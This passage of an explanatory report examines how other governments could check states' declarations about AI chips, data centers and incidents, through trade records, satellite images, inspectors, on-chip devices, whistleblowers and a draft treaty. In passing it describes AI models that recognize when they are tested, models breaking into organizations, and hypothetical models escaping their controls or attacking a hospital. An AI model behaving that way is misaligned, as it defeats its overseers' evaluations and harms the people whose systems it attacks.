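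A state can also train models on chips in another country. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models in data centers there and take them home. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts China's rented computing power from foreign cloud companies at about 1 million H100-equivalents this year, nearly as much as the whole declaration in the example. Renting it is generally legal. For reporting to cover computing done abroad, the countries hosting the chips would have to report who uses them, and their cloud companies would have to check who their customers really are.

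### Trade records and satellite images

Outsiders can run some checks without the state's cooperation. One is to compare two countries' records of the same trade, as the ozone secretariat does. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap justifies investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. The method also misses goods that smugglers hide from both customs services.

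Satellite images can reveal an undeclared data center, or show that a declared one is much larger than the state says. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test because it is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe how Epoch AI estimated its computing power from commercial satellite images and public documents:

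| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Count and measure the cooling units, and work out how much computer power they could cool | 286 megawatts in four buildings |
| Leave out the building that is not yet operating, and assume that 76% of the racks in the others are full | 170 megawatts |
| Fill the racks with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips |
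| Convert to H100-equivalents | 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 |

The campus has a third zone with nearly identical buildings, but these have so few cooling towers that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. To tell which of the other buildings were running, the researchers looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored streaks that turning fans leave in the images.

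The top of the estimate's range is almost four times the bottom. If China declared 20,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, other governments would have good reason to doubt it, but they could not use this estimate to disprove a declaration of 50,000 or 130,000. They also could not tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, because Huawei designed the servers for both.

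Outside estimates can be reasonably prompt. Epoch AI used an image taken on 18 August 2026 to judge that the third building was running, and the latest version of *Huawei Horinger*, its record of the site, dates from 6 November, 80 days later. If China filed a declaration each April, other governments would know about that building months before they received the declaration.

Small sites are much harder to find. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a secret project with 32,500 chips would need 68 megawatts for its computers alone, which would be hard to hide from anyone studying satellite images or electricity use. Two years later, the project that needed only 3,600 chips would use less than 8 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat outside data on Chinese computing as a lower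 bound, partly because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### Inspectors, outside testers and devices on chips

No international body inspects AI data centers today, but inspectors could count the chips in a data center, compare their serial numbers with sales records, and examine logs to see whether the chips were training a model. They would catch a state that had understated the size of a declared site or described a training center as one that serves customers. To find a site that the state had left out, they would also need the right to demand visits to undeclared places. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, but none has ever used it.

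Outside testers would check a different part of the declaration, the claims about what models can do. If a state said that none of its models could help a novice build a biological weapon, foreign experts could disprove this by getting one of the models to do so. If they failed, the statement might still be false, because capability tests are uncertain and some models recognize when they are being tested. Testers also need proof that the model they receive is the one the developer uses, and they can't test a model that the state has kept secret. AISI already tests American companies' models for the British government, but no state has a right to test another state's models.

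Engineers are also working on devices, on the chip or attached to it, that would keep a tamper-resistant record of how the chip was used. This record could show that a declared chip had done roughly the work its owner reported, so inspectors could visit less often. States could also reveal less, because the device could confirm the size of a training run without copying the model. Scher and colleagues say the technology is at an early stage, and that owners could probably get around it if nobody knew where the chips were, for instance by not installing the necessary software. The devices would therefore have to be used alongside a chip count.

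### What employees can report

Employees may know things that chip counts and photographs would not reveal, such as a test result that managers left out of a report. Defectors did much to expose the Soviet biological weapons program. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to come forward without leaving the country.

That protection has gaps in the United States. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many dangerous things an AI company might do are not yet illegal. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it, but he could not have relied on the law to protect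 him.

California now protects employees who raise concerns, but no equivalent federal law covers AI, and Congress has struggled with AI safety bills. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that an objection in the Senate blocked one such bill around the start of October. Such protection would also do little in a country where the state itself wants secrecy. Chinese police reprimanded Li Wenliang for warning a few colleagues about an outbreak, and an engineer who spoke up about a secret military model would risk far more.

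### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not specify them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also denies going back on its safety commitments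 (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term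 interests. They deny leaking a story about that subject to the press.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both sides could be sincere about Korbak. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, which left room for honest disagreement about what he was allowed to tell METR. Companies also have legitimate reasons to control such conversations. A careless message could reveal a security weakness, and if evaluators' contacts seemed to leak information, companies might stop giving evaluators access.

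METR had already published its report on the attack in late August, so a lot of information did leave OpenAI. But METR had access because the company allowed it, and METR depended on employees whom the company could dismiss. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their case to restrict evaluators, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The researchers also say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured that, but employees who don't know which conversations could get them dismissed have a reason to say less.

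Ordinary whistleblower protection might not have helped Korbak, who says he was doing his job, not reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. Governments that want to rely on evaluators could require developers to give evaluators access and to write down beforehand what staff may tell them. The letter asks OpenAI for such written rules. A developer could still dismiss someone for a real breach, but would have to identify the rule they broke.

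### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combine most of these checks in one plan. They think superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction, so they want the United States and China to lead an agreement to halt progress toward it. Much of their draft agreement covers verification because they don't expect the two countries to trust each other.

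The plan sorts training runs by size:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer could not train it under the agreement.

Intelligence agencies and police would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Governments would then track new chips from the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. At first, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips. Devices could take over some of the inspectors' work once the devices were good enough.

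Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training is banned, but they could pass 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in 18 days. The plan therefore guards much better against a banned run than against an unreported smaller one. If efficiency keeps improving at the present rate, in two years the same 16 chips could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today in less than seven months.

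For that reason the agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. Inspectors would also search permitted training runs for new methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give states 120 days to list and gather their chips. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they would send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the run's size. The agency would keep this information confidential unless it found a violation. A majority of its 15-member council could order an inspection of a suspicious site.

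### Objections to so much verification

The plan is very intrusive. Governments would monitor privately owned computers and question scientists about their work, and some would probably use these powers against critics. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They suggest keeping each power narrow and having several countries share control of it. Their argument will mainly persuade people who already think that superintelligence is near and dangerous. A government that only wanted honest declarations would not need the research ban or the interviews.

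Secrecy is a harder problem for any version of these checks. Inspectors who could confirm what a data center was doing might also learn how to copy it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. An agency that held the training code of rival countries would be an obvious target for spies. The United States gave a similar reason for rejecting biological weapons inspections in 2001. Counting chips reveals much less than reading code, so states are more likely to accept it first.

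The plan may also not work. Its designers say neither government is worried enough to agree to it yet. They doubt states would volunteer all their chips, because each side would assume the other was hiding some. They also warn that a single discovery can overturn the calculations. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would normally take roughly two years. If developers found another improvement that large and kept it secret, states could comply with the treaty's limits while training much more dangerous models than its drafters intended.

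Waiting makes these problems worse because the number of unaccounted-for chips keeps growing. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest later. Declarations of large data centers would fit that approach, since outsiders can already roughly check them against satellite images.

### Accidents leave different evidence

Most of these checks concern what a state has, and few of them would reveal an accident. When Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, the company was using its chips for the kind of testing it does all the time, so nothing about the chip count or the electricity bill would have looked unusual. Four hypothetical cases show who could discover what:

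| What the state leaves out | Chip counts and satellite images | Outside testers | Employees | Victims and security researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run at a secret site | Possibly | No | Yes | No |
| A declared model's ability to help make a pathogen | No | Yes, if the test works | Yes, if the developer has found it | Possibly, after release |
| A model that escapes its controls but stays inside the company's network | No | Only if they can read the logs | Yes, if they notice | No |
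| A model that breaks into a foreign hospital | No | Only if they can read the logs | Yes, if they notice | Yes, if they notice |

A state has the best chance of hiding an accident that stays inside a laboratory, because only the staff and any evaluators with access to the logs could contradict it. If the accident spreads to computers in another country, people whom the state does not control may detect the intrusion and can publish what they find, as Hugging Face did.

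But victims often miss an attack, as the two that Anthropic reached did. Even a victim that can prove an attack happened may not be able to say who was behind it, and then the developer's government can keep quiet.

Several sources that are each unlikely to expose an incident can together lead a government to report it. In the original reporting-choice example, a state reported only if the chance of discovery exceeded 40%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a victim exposes an incident and an independent 20% chance that an employee or evaluator does. Neither chance exceeds 40%, but the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, so the state reports. If employees and evaluators are too frightened to talk, the chance falls to 30% and the state does not report.
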